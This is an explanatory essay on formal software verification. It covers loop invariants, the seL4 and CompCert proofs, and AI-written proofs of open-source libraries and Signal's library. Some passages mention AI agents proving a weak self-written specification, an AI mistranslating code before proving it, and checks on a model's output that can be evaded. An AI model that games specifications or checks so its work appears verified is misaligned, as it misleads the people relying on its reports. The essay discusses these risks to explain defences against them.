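def divide(a, b):
    q = 0
    r = a
    while r >= b:
        r = r - b
        q = q + 1
    return q, r
```

Its specification is that if a is at least 0 and b is at least 1, the function stops and returns a quotient q and a remainder r such that

a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b

For 17 divided by 5, the variables have these values each time the program reaches the top of the loop:

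| q | r | q × 5 + r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 |

The last column never changes. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of a loop. Here the invariant is that a = q × b + r and r is at least 0. The proof has four steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because q is 0 and r is a.
2. Each pass keeps it true. Subtracting b from r and adding 1 to q gives (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which equals q × b + r. The program subtracts only when r is at least b, so r never becomes negative.
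3. The loop ends, because r falls by at least 1 on each pass and can't go below 0.
4. When the loop ends, r is less than b. Together with the invariant, this is the specification.

The same four steps cover every permitted pair of numbers, however many times the loop runs. If the programmer had typed ">" instead of ">=", the fourth step would fail, because r could then equal b. The function would divide 10 by 5 and return 1 with a remainder of 5.

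The specification excludes b = 0, so the proof doesn't cover it. The program meets its specification even though its loop runs forever when somebody divides by zero.

Finding invariants is often the hard part. The programming language Dafny automates much of this work, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that programmers often still have to supply invariants themselves and that most developers have never learned the logic involved.

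### The seL4 kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) described the first proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose operating system kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long.

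The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The most abstract description specifies only what the kernel may do. For example, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, may pick any task that is ready or leave the processor idle. The second description also specifies how the scheduler chooses, which is by trying the highest-priority tasks first. The third is the C code. The team proved that the second description permits everything the C code can do, and that the first permits everything the second permits.

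It follows that the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an infinite loop or uses an invalid memory address, even if an attacker wrote the applications running on it. But the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches were correct.

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About 9 of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into work specific to the seL4 proof. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

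Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to adapt the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but they were often enough to crash the kernel or create a security flaw. Ordinary use had exposed only a tenth of the 160 defects found. That total comes to about 18 per thousand lines of C, which is within the usual range of published estimates.

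Later proofs removed some of the assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the work to the kernel's binary code, the instructions that the processor runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that, on processors that this proof supports, users no longer have to trust the compiler. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, finished proving that the kernel stops applications on 64-bit Arm processors from obtaining information without authorisation.

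### The compiler that Csmith couldn't break

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, checked in Coq, that its translations preserve a program's meaning. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one version prints 7 and another prints 8, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

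CompCert also mistranslated some programs at first, but the errors came from outside its proof. Some arose in the front end, the part that reads the program's text, which nobody had verified at the time. Others arose because the proof relied on an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction stores a number in 16 bits, so the number can't be below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432.

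The team concluded that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" from CompCert's verified middle section, which improves the code during translation (quoted in Lipton, 2019, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*).

Part of the difference between the compilers could be due to size, because GCC, a widely used free compiler, is much larger than CompCert and makes more elaborate improvements to the code it compiles. Size doesn't as easily explain why the same tests exposed mistakes in CompCert's unverified front end but not in its verified middle.

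Testing and repair also made the other compilers much better. Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no mistranslations, while GCC mistranslated one. In another million tests, with CompCert 2.1, he detected no mistakes by CompCert, GCC or a third compiler, Clang. A million tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about three in a million, and that limit applies only to programs like the ones Csmith generates. CompCert's proof also covers programs that Csmith never generates.

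### A hundred and twenty-three libraries in a few weeks

AI has since made proofs take far less effort. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

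The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

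OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the XML-reading library libexpat that could cause a buffer overflow. Where Claude had to change a library first, the proof applies to the corrected version, not to copies already in use.

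The proofs cover 239 test programs, each running a single sequence of instructions on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux with a fixed amount of memory. An application that uses the same library in another way, or runs several sequences at once, may still crash.

A proof that a program doesn't crash doesn't show that its answers are right. An image library could return a black rectangle for every file and still satisfy a no-crash specification. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". Anthropic proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, by showing that it follows the published description of the format.

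In November, Google DeepMind verified the library behind the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties such as forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the library's unmodified machine code. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which is 0.4% of the length of the proofs but about three times the length of seL4's C code.

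### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and makes the model try again. He thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 got past Lean by exploiting a bug, but such cases are rare, and developers can fix the checker.

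A bad specification is a more common danger. Suppose the specification for the division function required only that a = q × b + r. A function that always returned q = 0 and r = a would meet it without dividing anything, and a checker would accept the proof. GenProg's empty list could also pass if the specification required only that the output be in order. An AI agent that writes both the program and the specification might therefore prove something useless. DeepMind's system reduces this risk by having people guide the specification and by preventing its proof-writing agents from changing the approved version.

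A model that translates a program before verifying it may also prove something that is true only of the translation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote a software toolkit in Lean and found enough problems for 16 sets of corrections. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not a way to establish that the original code is correct. If the model mistranslates a line, it may prove that the translation is safe while the original still fails. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided translation by working on the compiled programs, although they still needed an accurate description of the processor.

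Klein and colleagues conceded that their proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". They argued that a specification is still easier to check than code because it is simpler and shorter, about a third as long as the C code in seL4's case. That makes mistakes in the specification easier to spot, but not omissions. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, followed its specification when it shut off the engines too early.

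People can also test a specification. Anthropic had Claude write a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code, and prove that it followed a formal description of part of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results then matched the standard interpreter's on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 0.05%, or roughly 850 programs, involved known unusual cases. Such tests are useful only when there is already something to compare with.

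Some failures lie outside the usual specifications. A program can obtain another program's secret by timing its own work, because the other program may have left traces in a shared cache, the processor's small, fast memory. seL4's proofs about information don't cover these timing channels. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests in which some of them were impossible to close on the Intel-type and Arm processors studied, because the hardware gave the kernel no instruction that would clear the traces.

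### Trained models

The program that runs a language model is short enough to verify, but verifying it would establish very little about the model's answers. A proof could show that the program multiplies and adds the weights correctly, which would be just as true if the model were untrained.

People can prove some properties of the trained network itself. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0.5. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.3, so it outputs 1. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0, so the output is still 1. A tool can calculate the range of possible values layer by layer, and can sometimes prove that no small change to a picture will alter the label a network gives it.

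These ranges tend to become too wide in larger networks. Suppose two units both pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that keeps only the range of each unit calculates a range of −1 to 1. It could instead check every pattern of units being on or off, but the number of patterns doubles with each added unit.

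Even a successful proof might cover the wrong property. A network that recognises water birds by the lake behind them could be proven to keep the same label after every small change to a picture, and still mislabel a duck on a lawn. A proof that ruled out this mistake would need a definition of "duck" in terms of pixels, and people train networks largely because they can't write such definitions. Nobody has a full specification of "do what the user wants" for a language model either.

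Developers can instead verify a simpler program that checks the model's output. For example, a payment system could let a model propose refunds but reject any above £100. A proof that the check works would hold whatever the model proposed. But the system could still pay a hundred fraudulent refunds of £99 unless the specification also limited the total.

### Keeping unverified parts apart

The same approach works for unverified software. In Linux, drivers usually run inside the kernel, where a defect in one can damage everything else. seL4 runs nearly all of its drivers as ordinary applications. A faulty network driver may still lose messages, but it can't overwrite the kernel's memory if the proof's assumptions hold. According to Proofcraft, this isolation also keeps an attack on an unimportant application from spreading to a critical one.

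Isolation also reduces the number of interactions that designers have to consider. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, but if each part can communicate with only three others, there are just 150 direct connections. Failures can still spread through those connections, as when Cloudflare's oversized file reached the bot-detection program through the intended channel.

The barrier can have defects too. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of Linux that keeps virtual machines separate from the host computer. On 64-bit Arm processors, the flaw could let a virtual machine read and change the host's memory if the host allowed virtual machines to run inside one another. This is a good reason to verify the barrier first, since the safety of everything else depends on it.

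### What makes a proof expensive

Dividing a program into modules makes proofs easier as well. A function that calls "divide" can rely on its specification, so the proof doesn't have to examine the loop again. But when many functions share the same data, each of them has to preserve the invariants that the others depend on. The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants and recorded what it cost to update the proof after changes:

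| Change to seL4 | Amount of code | Work to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new request combining several existing ones | one day's programming | less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts and new ways of managing memory | 12% of the prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The single-use permissions were a small change, but they broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and updating the proof took 17% of the original effort. The effort depended more on how many other parts a change affected than on how many lines it changed. Three changes to one kernel can't establish a general rule, but they fit Minsky's concern about people patching a program without understanding the rest of it.

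Larger programs usually need longer proofs, and before AI could write proofs, the work involved kept most software unverified. Yet a program's length doesn't determine how far it departs from its specification. The mistakes the seL4 team found in the C code were mostly small slips, so a complexity metric would have given the kernel almost the same score before the proof, when it had 144 undiscovered defects, as after it.
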